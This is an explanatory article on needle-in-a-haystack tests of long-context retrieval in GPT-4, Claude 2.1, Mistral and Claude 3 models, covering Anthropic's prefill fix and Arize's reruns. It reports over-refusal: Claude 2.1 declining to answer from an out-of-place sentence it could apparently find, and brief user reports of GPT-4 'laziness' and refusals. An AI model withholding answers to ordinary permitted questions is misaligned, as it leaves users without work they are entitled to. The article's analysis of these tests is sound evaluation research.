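# Aparna Dhinakaran's needle-in-a-haystack tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1

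## The original test and Anthropic's reply

A needle-in-a-haystack test measures how reliably a language model can report one fact (the needle) placed in a very long text (the haystack). The tester puts the fact at a known position, gives the model the whole text and a question about the fact, and checks the answer. The developer Greg Kamradt ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in November 2023. Claude 2.1 did poorly, and Anthropic replied that the model was often reluctant to state a fact that looked out of place.

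Aparna Dhinakaran, co-founder and chief product officer of Arize AI, published her own versions of the test between December 2023 and mid-2024. Arize AI makes software that developers use to evaluate and monitor their AI applications.

### Long prompts and why developers use them

Language models read text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and the instructions, documents and question must all fit inside it. When Anthropic launched Claude 2.1, it said the model's 200,000-token window was equivalent to roughly 150,000 words. Engadget gave the entire *Odyssey* as an example of what would fit, in *Anthropic's ChatGPT rival Claude can now analyze 150,000 words in one prompt*. GPT-4 Turbo, the version of GPT-4 that Kamradt tested, had a window of 128,000 tokens, or about 100,000 words.

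(The two companies' tokens are not quite the same size. Durner, in *Claude 2.1*, found Anthropic's way of cutting text into tokens about 12% less efficient than OpenAI's on an English legal text, so a given number of tokens holds somewhat less text for Claude.)

Both context windows are small by later standards. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *20 posts tagged "long-context"* that million-token windows had become generally available for two Claude models.

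Many applications fill these windows by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program looks up documents that seem relevant to the user's question, often in a vector database, which finds texts by similarity of meaning, and adds them to the prompt along with the question. Even if the lookup works perfectly, the answer can be wrong because the model may miss the one line that matters. *The Needle In a Haystack Test* (Dhinakaran and Jolley, 2024) gives this risk as the reason for testing, since the prompt in a RAG system is often crammed with retrieved text, instructions and template wording, from which the model has to pick a specific detail.

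A long window also tempts developers to skip the lookup and paste in everything they have. Whether that is wise depends on how well the model handles that much text.

### Kamradt's procedure

Kamradt's haystack was a collection of essays by Paul Graham, a programmer and investor who writes mostly about start-ups. The needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day". The needle was unrelated to the essays, and this mismatch turned out to matter a good deal.

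A single trial went like this:

1. Choose a length for the haystack, in tokens, and cut the essays to fit.
2. Choose a depth for the needle, from 0% (the top of the text) to 100% (the bottom), and insert the sentence there.
3. Give the model the text, ask it about the thing to do in San Francisco, and tell it to use only the text supplied.
4. Have GPT-4 grade the answer for accuracy.

Kamradt then repeated the trial for every combination of length and depth. Depth is the needle's relative position, so the amount of text around it also depends on the length. At 25% depth in a 128,000-token context, about 32,000 tokens come before the needle and 96,000 after it. At the same depth in a 10,000-token context, only about 2,500 come before it.

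The results go into a heatmap, a grid in which each cell's colour shows the accuracy for one combination of text length and needle depth. Length increases from left to right and depth from top to bottom, so a patch of low-accuracy cells in the upper right means the model had trouble finding needles near the beginning of long texts.

Dhinakaran and Jolley write that Kamradt asked for the *best* thing to do in San Francisco, which matches the wording of the needle, but Anthropic gave the question in its reply as "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"

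### What the two runs found

Kamradt tested GPT-4 on 8 November 2023 and Claude 2.1 on 21 November, according to the page for his code, *Needle In A Haystack*. An early version of the code's instructions lists GPT-4 as the grader, so GPT-4 graded its own answers in the first run.

His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, describe both designs. He tested GPT-4 (the version labelled 1106-preview) at 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and 15 depths, 225 cells in all, and ran the longer lengths twice to get a larger sample. Most cells scored 100%, seven scored 0%, and another twenty scored between 40% and 85%. Recall began to weaken at long lengths when the needle was between 10% and 50% depth. Dhinakaran and Jolley, reading the same heatmap, say that recall began to decline above 64,000 tokens and fell sharply at 100,000 and beyond, though GPT-4 still did well when the needle was the first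 sentence.

GPT-4 must have given partial marks when grading, because the slides contain scores such as 40%, 65% and 85%, whereas two all-or-nothing trials can only average 0%, 50% or 100%. Each cell is based on only one or two trials, so a single bad cell is weak evidence about that length and depth. The pattern across neighbouring cells is stronger evidence.

For Claude 2.1, Kamradt used a finer grid of 1,225 cells, with 35 lengths of up to 200,000 tokens and 35 depths. He spaced the depths along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, which puts most of them near the start or end of the document. Twenty of the 35 depths fall in the first or last tenth and only seven in the middle half, so a plain average over the whole grid would give the middle half only a fifth of the weight.

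Claude's accuracy fell as the text grew longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* put the first losses at about 24,000 tokens and the steep drop at about 90,000, but reported nearly perfect recall at the beginning and end of the document. Published readings of the region in between conflict. The Decoder reported the worst losses in the middle and towards the bottom, while Dhinakaran and Jolley saw accuracy generally improve as the needle moved down. The Decoder advised developers to work in pieces of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens if accuracy matters, even when the window holds 200,000, or to use a vector database.

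### Anthropic's explanation and the added sentence

Anthropic replied in a blog post in early December 2023, agreeing that Claude 2.1 often failed to give the sandwich answer. A typical response began "Unfortunately the essay does not provide a definitive answer", as quoted from the post in flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims*.

AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* reproduces Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic had trained the model on data meant to reduce inaccuracies, in part by teaching it not to answer a question when the document did not contain enough information to justify an answer. The company believed this training had also made the model less likely to answer from a single sentence that was out of place in its document. It did not say whether general or more specific training data was responsible.

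Anthropic's other measurements of the model fit this explanation. The company reported in its *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* that Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely than Claude 2.0 to demur when it might otherwise have stated something false. It also gave 30% fewer incorrect answers to questions about long documents, and mistakenly concluded that a document supported a claim three to four times less often. A model that had become so much more reluctant to accept claims would probably sometimes reject a good one too.

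The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes a second case from Anthropic's post. The researchers put a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" in the middle of a legal text and asked Claude 2.1 about it. The model did not recognise the holiday.

Anthropic's remedy was a prefill, which is text that the developer writes as the start of the model's answer. It used "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". A language model continues the text it is given, and after these words the natural continuation is a sentence copied from the haystack rather than an apology about missing information. Chatbot users usually cannot write the start of a reply, but they could ask the chatbot to begin with the same words, and The Decoder expected this to have a similar effect.

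With the prefill, Claude 2.1's score rose from 27% to 98%.

Sources disagree about what raised the score. Dhinakaran and Jolley credit two changes by Anthropic, replacing the needle with a detail from the essay itself and adding the line to the prompt. Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, reports that the added line was enough by itself, and The Decoder also credits the line. Anthropic's post, as quoted by flyingpenguin, confirms this second account. Anthropic wrote there that the extra sentence alone accounted for the whole improvement, and that it had measured this "on the original evaluation", so the sandwich needle was unchanged. Anthropic tested a sentence native to the text in a separate experiment. Claude 2.1 had much less trouble with that sentence, and the added line improved those results too. Dhinakaran and Jolley seem to have treated the two experiments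 as one.

The 27% also comes from Anthropic, although Dhinakaran and Jolley present it as the result of the initial testing. Kamradt's slides contain no overall score for Claude 2.1, only the grid and the remark that accuracy fell with length. Anthropic probably reran his test and measured both figures itself, since Dhinakaran and Jolley call its work a re-run and Willison calls the evaluation Anthropic's own. But "original evaluation" could also refer to an average that Anthropic took of Kamradt's results.

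### Failing to find and declining to answer

A trial is a miss when the correct needle does not appear in the answer. This can happen because the model did not find the sentence, or because it found the sentence but would not assert its claim. Kamradt's grading scored both as low accuracy, but a developer would respond to them differently. If the model cannot find the sentence, the developer needs to shorten the prompt or improve the lookup. If the model finds it but declines to assert the claim, a change of wording may be enough, though a developer who works with unreliable documents might prefer to keep the caution.

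The prefill result is good evidence that declining to answer played a large part in the model's earlier failures. The added words don't mention San Francisco or the needle's location, yet the model produced the right sentence in nearly every trial, so it must have been able to find it. But the words also change the task from answering a question to picking out a sentence, which may have improved the search itself. Anthropic doesn't separate these two effects in its explanation, which is that the prompt overrides the model's reluctance by directing it to look for relevant sentences first.

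Kamradt's heatmap is harder to explain by reluctance alone. A tip about sandwiches is as out of place in 10,000 tokens about start-ups as in 150,000, so if the only problem were reluctance to rely on out-of-place sentences, Claude 2.1 should have done about equally badly at every length. Instead, it got worse as the text grew. Perhaps more unrelated text increases this reluctance, though nobody tested this at the time. Some of the misses at long lengths may also have been real failures to find the needle. Anthropic had acknowledged in its appendix that its first implementation of long windows sometimes missed information midway through a text, and that Claude 2.1 was meant to improve on this. A mixture of reluctance and real failures seems most likely.

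In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting*, one contributor pointed out that Anthropic's post was about reluctance to respond, not retrieval accuracy. A follow-up in the thread added that an outsider cannot easily tell the two apart, because a model may say that it *cannot* do something when the honest reply would be that it does not know.

The blog flyingpenguin raised another possibility, that the refusal was correct, because the needle names the best thing to do and the question asked for the most fun one, which may be different. If Anthropic's version of the question is the right one, some of Claude's misses were literal readings of a carelessly worded question. This is a fair criticism of the San Francisco test, but it doesn't explain the National Needle Hunting Day case. The blog also accused Anthropic of moving the goalposts by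 accepting a "relevant" sentence in place of an answer. That goes too far if the aim is to learn whether the model can find the needle, since it still had to produce the right sentence out of thousands. But the 98% is generous as a measure of whether the model will *answer* the question.

The Decoder cautioned that the fix might work only in the scenario Anthropic had tested and was not guaranteed to help GPT-4 Turbo. A contributor to the forum thread worried about hallucination, where the model makes something up. The test could not have revealed this problem, because the sandwich sentence was always in the document. A prefill that presupposes a relevant sentence looks harmless under those conditions but may look much worse when the document contains no answer.

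Anthropic's later tests showed that Claude 2.1's high recall with the prefill did not depend on one sentence about Dolores Park. For its *Model Card Claude 3* (2024), Anthropic drew at random from 30 pairs of needles and questions and used two haystacks, one of Graham's essays and one of Wikipedia articles mixed with legal, financial and medical documents. It ran 20 variations for each combination of length and position. Every prompt ended with nearly the same words as before, which Anthropic said "improves recall by reducing refusals". Claude 2.1 averaged 94.5% over all lengths and 92.7% at 200,000 tokens. Anthropic published no matching scores without the prefill, so it is less clear how much the prefill contributed. These trials, too, always had a needle to find.

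One answer in the same document shows that a model can find a sentence without vouching for it. Claude 3 Opus, a newer model, had to find a sentence about the best pizza toppings among essays on programming and start-ups. It quoted the sentence correctly, then added that it seemed very out of place and that someone might have inserted it as a joke or a test. Kamradt's procedure could not record this kind of comment. Dhinakaran's team reran the test on Claude 2.1 with and without the prefill, and replaced the sentence about the sandwich with something a program could check for directly.

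## How Dhinakaran's team changed the test and what it found

Dhinakaran announced the new version in an eight-post thread on X on 15 December 2023. In the first post, which the blogger Bryan Whiting reproduced, Dhinakaran wrote that Kamradt had allowed the team to build on his work and called the result a "much more rigorous test". The code was public from the start. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the creation of Arize's copy of Kamradt's repository to 14 December and lists it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. Dhinakaran and Jolley gave a fuller account in their article of 2 February 2024.

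### A new needle for every trial

Kamradt used the same sentence and question in every trial. Arize's code creates a new needle for each trial by pairing a random number with a random city. The number originally had seven digits, but testers can choose another length, according to *Enhancements in Random Number Quiz for Improved Evals Performance*, a post in Arize's online community.

Arize said it used a random number because of caching. If the needle never changes, a system that has stored an earlier answer could return it without searching the text. A fresh number prevents this. It also leaves only about a one-in-ten-million chance of guessing the seven digits, and a model can't have memorized it in training because the code has only just generated it. The Dolores Park sentence, by contrast, could easily end up in the training data of later models, since people discussed it widely online.

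Because the city is random, the question changes as well. A question about a city's number has only one answer in the text, which removes the ambiguity between the "best" and the "most fun" thing to do in San Francisco.

But the new needle was as out of place as the old one, because a random number assigned to a city had no more to do with the essays in the haystack than a sentence about a sandwich did. If Anthropic was right that Claude 2.1 was reluctant to rely on sentences that didn't belong in their document, the random number should have triggered the same reluctance.

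Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention*, used Arize's version to test their own models at the University of California, Berkeley. With the needle and question they give as an example, and an arbitrary length and depth, a trial would go roughly like this (an illustration, not a record of one of Arize's trials):

1. The code picks San Francisco and the number 2521233.
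2. It cuts the essays to 100,000 tokens and inserts "The magic number for San Francisco is 2521233" at 25% depth, with about 25,000 tokens before it.
3. The model receives the essays and the question "What is the magic number for San Francisco?", with an instruction to reply UNANSWERABLE if it can't find the answer.
4. The code searches the reply for 2521233. If the number is there, the trial is a success. Otherwise it is a miss.

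The next trial would have another city and another number.

### Scoring by text search

Kamradt had GPT-4 grade the answers. Dhinakaran's team replaced the grader with "rails," Arize's term for code that reduces a model's free-text answer to one of a few allowed results, in this test the correct number or "unanswerable".

Dhinakaran and Jolley wanted to stop long-winded answers from losing marks. A grader might mark down an answer that surrounds the right fact with caveats, but a text search checks only for the number. They put Claude's poor showing down partly to its being "a bit wordier" than other models, but wordiness doesn't lower a score under their method. Claude's misses in this test must therefore have another cause, though the article doesn't draw this conclusion.

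A text search for 2521233 would miss a correct answer written as 2,521,233, and neither the article nor Arize's list of changes mentions a step that removes commas. The risk was probably small for Claude, because its prompt had it first copy out the sentence containing the answer, which would normally preserve the number's format. GPT-4 and the Mistral models had no such instruction. But if a model regularly added commas, the search would produce misses at every length and depth. The misses that Dhinakaran and Jolley describe for GPT-4 and Claude are concentrated in one part of the heatmap, so commas can't explain the pattern.

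The scoring removes the grader's judgement from the test, but an UNANSWERABLE reply doesn't show whether Claude 2.1 failed to find the needle or found it and rejected it as unreliable.

The team also ran a test with no needle in the text, to see how well a model recognises that the answer is missing. This could have shown whether Anthropic's prefill leads a model to quote something even when there is nothing to find, but Dhinakaran and Jolley report no results from it.

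### Three days, two hours or minutes

The original test took three days in both of Arize's accounts, but the new running time differs. Dhinakaran and Jolley give it as "two hours" in their article, while Arize's community post has the GPT-4 test running in "minutes". Both could be true, since the post refers only to GPT-4 and the article's figure may cover a larger set of runs.

Arize credits most of the time saved to Phoenix, its open-source evaluation library. Dropping GPT-4 as the grader would not have saved much time, because grading a one-line answer is quick compared with reading 100,000 tokens of essays. The library probably sent many trials to the model at once. Because the test took only hours, the team was able to try several models and prompts.

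Arize sells evaluation tools, and the test also served as an advertisement for one of them. One of the article's main conclusions is that developers need to evaluate retrieval and model performance throughout development and deployment, which is the service Arize provides. This commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the claims of speed and rigour. It matters less for the comparison of models, since none of them was Arize's and anyone could rerun the code.

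### Four models

The team tested GPT-4 (GPT-4 Turbo, according to the thread), Claude 2.1 and two Mistral models, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B Instruct. A commenter on Arize's *anyscale office presentation research on retrieval* noticed that the code for a follow-up test in February 2024 used the 1106-preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, so the December run probably did too. Kamradt had tested the same version.

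Claude got a different prompt from GPT-4 and the Mistral models. Volcengine's *RAG评估*, a Chinese version of the article, reproduces the wording of both. The template for GPT-4 and the Mistral models was short and called for brief, direct answers from the supplied text only. Claude's was much longer. It had the question both before and after the essays, a statement that someone had inserted a sentence containing the answer, and an assurance that the sentence was there. The instructions were then to find that sentence, copy it out and answer from it. Both templates allowed UNANSWERABLE as a response.

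Dhinakaran and Jolley deliberately used different templates to compare the models at their best. This means the prompts could partly explain a difference between the models' results. In this case, the difference in prompts makes GPT-4's result more impressive, because GPT-4 did better without being told that the needle existed. In a talk the following summer, *LLM Evals That Work IRL*, Dhinakaran (2024) said that GPT-4 was "for sure better" than Claude 2.1 at retrieving the fact.

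For both models, the new heatmaps looked much like Kamradt's, with most misses in the upper right, where the text was long and the needle was near the beginning. This is probably the rerun's most useful finding, because Kamradt's pattern could have been a quirk of the sandwich sentence, the wording of the question or GPT-4's grading. Dhinakaran's team changed all three, and the misses still gathered in the same region. LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models, later saw something similar when it hid several needles in one text. GPT-4 consistently retrieved the needles towards the end and missed those at the beginning.

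The Mistral models are harder to rank because their context windows were much shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. Mixtral's held about 32,000 tokens, a quarter as many. Dhinakaran and Jolley write that Mixtral "greatly outperformed" their expectations for such a small model and did far better than Mistral 7B Instruct.

The Mistral models were therefore never tested at the lengths where GPT-4's recall declined, since in Kamradt's run it held up until about 64,000 tokens. A clean heatmap up to 32,000 tokens is a good result, but GPT-4 also did well in that range. Dhinakaran seems to have had this in mind in the December thread, writing that GPT-4 was "pretty good in that region in general" and that it would be interesting to see how Mistral performed with larger windows.

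The article also generalises from Mixtral's success to other mixture-of-experts models, which contain several sub-networks and use only some of them for each token. Dhinakaran and Jolley write that these models "do much better for retrieval evals". The comparison with Mistral 7B Instruct alone can't support that claim, because Mixtral is also several times larger, and its size could equally explain the difference.

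### Claude 2.1 with and without the prefill

The team ran Claude 2.1 twice, once with the long template unchanged and once with Anthropic's words added at the end. Misses fell 55%, from 165 to 74.

The change that Dhinakaran and Jolley describe as "a 10 word instruction" at the end of the prompt is actually a prefill. In the template that Volcengine reproduces, Anthropic's words come after the label that opens the model's turn, so Claude receives them as the beginning of its own answer. The phrase has nine words, and the article's count of ten probably includes the label, which Willison (2023) also quotes as part of the addition. A model can disregard an instruction in the user's turn, but it can't change an opening that the developer has already written. A developer who put the same words in the user's turn would therefore be running a different experiment and might get different results.

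The effect is surprising in that the prefill added hardly any information. Claude's template already told it to find the relevant sentence first and stated that there was one. But the prefill made Claude start by quoting something, when it could otherwise have replied UNANSWERABLE straight away. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from preventing that immediate reply, which the template itself had offered as an option. A count of how many of the 165 misses were UNANSWERABLE would test this idea, but the article doesn't give one.

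The article also doesn't give the number of trials, so it is hard to turn the misses into percentages. If Arize used one of Kamradt's two grids and ran each cell once, the results would be as follows.

| Trials per run | Accuracy without prefill | Accuracy with prefill | Misses expected at 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 (15 by 15) | 27% | 67% | 4 or 5 |
| 1,225 (35 by 35) | 87% | 94% | 24 or 25 |

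The smaller grid is more likely. Dhinakaran and Jolley write that their results for Claude without the prefill were close to Kamradt's, and Kamradt's heatmap showed a steep drop from about 90,000 tokens, less than halfway along the range. The larger grid's overall accuracy of 87% would be hard to reconcile with that drop. The smaller grid gives 27%, which matches Anthropic's figure for Claude without the prefill, although the needles and prompts were different and the match could be a coincidence. Accuracy therefore probably rose from about 27% to about 67%, but these figures are inferred from the miss counts, and Arize did not publish them.

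On either grid, the fall from 165 misses to 74 is much too large to be luck, and the team did not reproduce Anthropic's 98%. A 98% score with 74 misses would require about 3,700 trials.

The prefill removed about 97% of the misses in Anthropic's test, where the miss rate fell from 73% to 2%, but only 55% in Arize's. Anthropic's result suggests that nearly all of Claude's failures came from reluctance, while Arize's leaves room for many real failures to find the needle. Some of Arize's 74 remaining misses may also have come from reluctance, since Claude could still begin with the prefilled words and then write that no sentence was relevant. But the prefill did not eliminate the misses, even though the model was told there was an answer.

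The two tests differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference explains Anthropic's much better result. The needle was different, and a sentence recommending a sandwich may be easier to pick out than one about a city's number. The rest of the prompt was different too, including the UNANSWERABLE option.

### Where to put important text

In the 2024 talk, Dhinakaran advised developers who use RAG to pay attention to where they put the most important material, depending on how much text they supply, because the models had the most difficulty with facts that came early in a long text. This advice is easy to follow, since the program that assembles a RAG prompt already has to put the documents in some order and could put the most relevant ones near the end.

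The advice applies mainly to very long prompts. In Kamradt's run, GPT-4 found the needle at every depth in shorter texts, so a developer who supplies a few thousand tokens of documents would have gained little by rearranging them. The first sentence was also an exception, since both models found the needle there even in long texts. These results cover only two models, both from 2023. The talk's written summary recommends that developers test placement with their own prompts and lengths, and cautions that the heatmaps don't establish a best position for every application.

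As with Kamradt's heatmaps, a block of mostly red cells is better evidence than any single cell, particularly when a second team finds the same block with a different needle. But every cell in a heatmap uses the same kind of needle, the same haystack and the same prompt, so adding more cells doesn't show what would happen if one of those changed. Claude's two heatmaps illustrate this, since the only difference between the tests was nine words in the prompt.

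The green areas don't show that long prompts can replace RAG, because the test didn't compare the two. Whiting, impressed that a model could recall a seven-digit number from 126,000 tokens, wondered whether RAG might be "only a short term thing", but acknowledged the missing comparison in some closing questions. The test's red areas were also in the long prompts that would have to replace RAG.

A high score may partly reflect training in looking up facts. Liu and colleagues trained versions of their model on different mixtures of ordinary chat and questions about facts in long documents, then measured needle retrieval. Accuracy was 31% with chat alone, 96% with 30% document questions, and 100% with 60% or more. But scores on a separate conversation test fell from 5.8 with chat alone to 2.42 with document questions alone. A developer who chose by needle retrieval alone would have picked one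 of the two versions with the lowest conversation scores.

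## Tests that asked for a calculation as well as a search

People who use a RAG application usually want a summary, a comparison or a figure calculated from other figures, rather than one sentence copied from a document. The model therefore has to find the facts and then use them to produce an answer. In February 2024, Dhinakaran's team began to test both steps together.

Dhinakaran and Jolley gave their reasons in a second article. Nearly all new evaluations of RAG systems dealt with retrieval, they wrote, but many of the applications they saw in production had to work the retrieved fact into a more complicated response, a stage they called generation, the G in RAG. Arize AI's *Evaluating the Generation Stage in RAG*, a shorter account of the tests, gives the example of a business that retrieves its revenue data to report percentage growth, which a model could miscalculate even after finding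 the revenue for both years.

The first results came out on 12 February, the day before a San Francisco meetup where Kamradt was to speak. Arize AI wrote in its notice for the event, *Evaluating LLMs* (2024), that the builders of large models were "effectively grading their own homework". The team first compared GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, and added Anthropic's newer Claude 3 Opus in March.

### Turning two numbers into a date

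For the first test, the team hid two random numbers in texts of varying length, at varying depths. The model had to make a date from them, with the month coming from the first number and the day from the second. For 4827143 and 17, the steps are:

1. Find 4827143.
2. Take its last digit, 3, and add 1 to get 4.
3. Turn 4 into a month, April.
4. Find 17 and use it as the day.
5. Answer April 17th.

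The last digit can be anything from 0 to 9, so adding 1 always gives a real month, from January to October.

The arithmetic is easy, but any mistake makes the answer wrong. The model can miss either number, as in the plain retrieval test. It gets May 17th if it takes the first digit instead of the last, and March 17th if it doesn't add 1. These dates look as plausible as the right one, so a user who sees only the answer can't tell it's wrong.

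Each extra step also adds a chance of failure. If a model finds each number 90% of the time, independently, and gets the calculation right 90% of the time, it will have both numbers in 81% of trials and the correct date in 73%. A score on the date test is therefore not comparable with a score for finding a single number.

Neither model did well at first, but Claude 2.1 succeeded almost four times as often as GPT-4, which had been better at plain retrieval. The team then told GPT-4 to "explain yourself then answer the question". In later tests involving dates, GPT-4's results were flawless, and Claude improved too, but by less.

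Dhinakaran and Jolley's text gives no success rates or trial counts for these results. Because Claude can't have scored above 100%, the ratio of its score to GPT-4's means that GPT-4 first scored little more than 25% at most, and probably less, since Claude also did poorly. GPT-4's later perfect score was therefore at least a roughly fourfold improvement. The article's takeaways list a smaller figure, "more than 2x", which the co-author's summary in Arize AI's forum applies to "an array of tasks". That figure may be an average that includes tasks on which GPT-4 had less room to improve.

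"Flawless" is also hard to interpret without the number of trials. If a model gives 20 correct answers in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 200 correct answers, the upper limit falls to 1.5%.

The perfect score is also odd because it required GPT-4 to find two numbers every time, and in December it had often missed a single number near the beginning of a very long text. The date tests may have used shorter texts. Or perhaps writing an explanation helped GPT-4 with the search as well as the calculation, in which case a different prompt might also have prevented some of its earlier misses.

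### Did Claude's wordiness help?

Dhinakaran and Jolley attribute Claude's early lead to its tendency to explain its answers at length, while GPT-4 gave short replies. This is plausible because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. Once the model has written that the last digit is 3 and that 3 plus 1 is 4, it only has to convert 4 to April. A model that answers straight away has to complete all the steps before it writes the first word of the date.

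Asking a model to write out its steps is called chain-of-thought prompting. The order in Arize's instruction matters because an explanation written after the answer can't improve the answer.

The best evidence for this account is GPT-4's improvement, since the model and the task stayed the same and the team describes only one change to the prompt. Claude's smaller gain also fits, because Claude was already explaining its answers. In the December test, the team regarded the wordiness as a nuisance that could lower a model's score. In a talk in June 2024, Dhinakaran called it "more of a feature versus a bug".

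The added line may also have helped through repetition, since a model that explains itself will usually restate the question and the numbers it has found. This could be useful even without any reasoning. In a March 2024 discussion, transcribed in Welsh's *Anthropic Claude 3*, Aman Khan, a product manager at Arize, said that repetition seemed to be the trick "even more than perhaps chain of thought", and that simply repeating the instruction in the prompt produced much stronger results.

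Dhinakaran and Jolley suggested that explaining might reinforce the right answer "in embedding/attention space" (the model's internal processing), but they reported no measurements of it. A simpler experiment would have helped, such as comparing the "explain yourself" prompt with one that only repeated the question and one that asked for an equally long answer without any working. The team could also have checked whether the wrong dates followed from a wrong step in the explanation.

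Arize's prompt may have been partly responsible for GPT-4's short replies. If the date test initially used templates like those from December, the first comparison was between GPT-4, which had been told to be brief, and a model told to copy out the relevant sentence first. The new line would then have removed a disadvantage that the team had created.

The ranking depended on the prompt. Claude 2.1 led by almost four to one with the first wording, and GPT-4 led with the second. Arize AI asked whether comparing a verbose model with a terse one was comparing "apples to apples", and proposed that evaluators also record the average length of the answers. This would be useful, though length alone doesn't show whether the extra words include steps of the calculation.

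The commenter in Arize AI's community forum who had noticed the older GPT-4 Turbo in the code raised a different objection to the comparison. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) had announced an updated version on 25 January, more than two weeks before the results came out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5*, the update was supposed to fix the "lazy" behavior developers had complained about, such as leaving code unfinished. The commenter wondered whether the newer version would do better on the same test, but suspected that laziness involved more than short answers, since some users were reporting refusals.

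A newer GPT-4 might have reduced Claude's early lead, so it was reasonable to ask which version was tested. The answer doesn't affect the finding about the prompt, because the older GPT-4 went from a poor score to a perfect one without a change of model, and no newer version could have beaten a perfect score.

### Other tasks and Claude 3 Opus

The team also had the models join strings, format amounts of money and do modulo arithmetic, which finds the remainder after a division (17 modulo 5 is 2). The results below come from Arize's articles and Khan's comments.

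| Task | What the model had to do after finding the text | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| String concatenation | Join pieces of text | All models did well |
| Money formatting | Round numbers, write them as currency and calculate a percentage change | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus almost flawless, Claude 2.1 worse |
| Date mapping | Turn two numbers into a month and day | Claude 2.1 ahead of GPT-4 at first; GPT-4 flawless with the new prompt and still ahead of Claude 3 Opus in March |
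| Modulo arithmetic | Calculate remainders | Within reach of GPT-4 and Claude with well-structured prompts |

The money test comes closest to what a business might need. Khan described a version in which the model retrieved two random numbers, rounded them, formatted them and calculated the growth from one to the other. A model can find both numbers and divide correctly but still get the wrong answer if it rounds at the wrong point. For example, growth from 1.44 million to 1.56 million is 8.3%, but rounding the figures to 1.4 million and 1.6 million first makes it 14.3%.

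Claude 2.1's wordiness probably doesn't fully explain its lead in the first date tests, because it was just as wordy here and fell behind. According to *Claude 3 Opus*, a post in Arize AI's forum, Claude 2.1 "wasn't even close to usable" on complex tests that involved retrieval, arithmetic, rounding and formatting.

Arize's accounts of these tasks differ in places. According to the shorter one, small mistakes became more common as the text grew, and GPT-4 made minor rounding errors in larger contexts. Dhinakaran and Jolley write that accuracy in the money test barely changed with length but was generally lower when the needle was near the beginning. They also conclude that language models are "still not great at math", while according to the shorter account the models generally handled modulo and percentage calculations well. The accounts may describe different runs or just differ in emphasis.

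Claude 3 Opus was a large improvement on Claude 2.1. Khan called the difference on date mapping "night and day". The forum post described Opus as the first real competitor to GPT-4, but warned against concluding that Opus was better.

Claude 3 Opus did very well when it had to find numbers and calculate with them, but its accuracy fell when it only had to find them. Under equal conditions this should rarely happen, because a model can't normally calculate with a number it hasn't found. Jolley and Dhinakaran could not explain the result. They thought it strange enough to suggest "some mistake in our process" and said they were planning more tests. The version of the article for a wider readership, *Tips for Getting the Generation Part Right in Retrieval Augmented Generation* in Towards Data Science, mentions the planned tests but not the possible mistake, which makes the drop look more like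 a fact about the model.

The most likely cause seems to be a mistake, or at least a difference between the two set-ups. The models may have been asked for an explanation in one experiment and only a number in the other. The scoring may also have caused it, since a text search like the one used in December could miss a number written with commas, and a date such as April 17th has none. Both are guesses, but anyone with the models' answers could check them quickly.

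Dhinakaran and Jolley argued that the drop, "if anything", confirmed that developers should test retrieval and generation separately. The advice is sensible, but the drop is poor support for it because the test may have been faulty.

Arize does not appear to have published the follow-up. In June Dhinakaran said she had newer results for Opus, but they were not in the slides. Ecosyste.ms, which checked Arize's copy of the test code in August 2024, listed the last change as 4 April.

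### Model evals and task evals

Dhinakaran gave the June talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for people who build applications with language models. She began by distinguishing two kinds of evaluation, or "evals". Model evals compare models to help a developer choose one, while task evals check whether a particular application does its job. She classed the needle-in-a-haystack test as a model eval, along with public leaderboards and MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and told the audience that most of them probably cared more about task evals.

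The date and money tests are also model evals, and Dhinakaran presented them that way. They require more than plain retrieval, but they still use random numbers and are still meant to rank models.

Dhinakaran's main example of a task eval was a shopping assistant. A customer asks whether there are any current promotions on a Samsung phone. To answer, the application must choose a function to call, and it has one for promotions and another for product searches. It chooses the product search, so all its later steps are based on the wrong function. A needle test would not have predicted this error, because it doesn't involve choosing between functions.

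Dhinakaran showed how to address a failed request by adding it to a set of test cases, changing the prompt or the function's description, and rerunning all the cases. Dhinakaran also advised developers to have the evaluator explain each verdict, since the word "incorrect" alone gives them little idea of what to fix.

Dhinakaran warned against relying only on numerical scores when a second language model acts as the judge, as it does in many task evals. Arize asked models to rate how bad the spelling errors in a document were. A document with about 80% of its text corrupted and another with about 11% both got a 10. The same caution applies to the partial marks in Kamradt's original test.

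In March, according to Welsh's transcript, Khan had similarly said that even if a model does well on a haystack test, a developer who pastes in an entire financial filing and asks for a calculation will probably still want a separate check on the answer.

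## What one retrieval score says about using long texts

### Three needles in the same haystack

Kamradt's needle was a tip about San Francisco, a city that large language models have read a great deal about in training. Machlab and Battle (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, tested how much the choice of needle matters. The two researchers, from the software company VMware, hid three needles in Paul Graham's essays and ran each one on nine models:

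- **San Francisco:** Kamradt's sentence about the sandwich and Dolores Park.
- **Thornfield Hollow:** the same sentence with an invented town and an invented park.
- **PistachioAI:** a sentence saying that an invented company received a patent before its Series A, an early round of investment.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 68.2% on San Francisco, 93.7% on Thornfield Hollow and 100% on PistachioAI. The essays and the instruction to use only the supplied text were the same each time.

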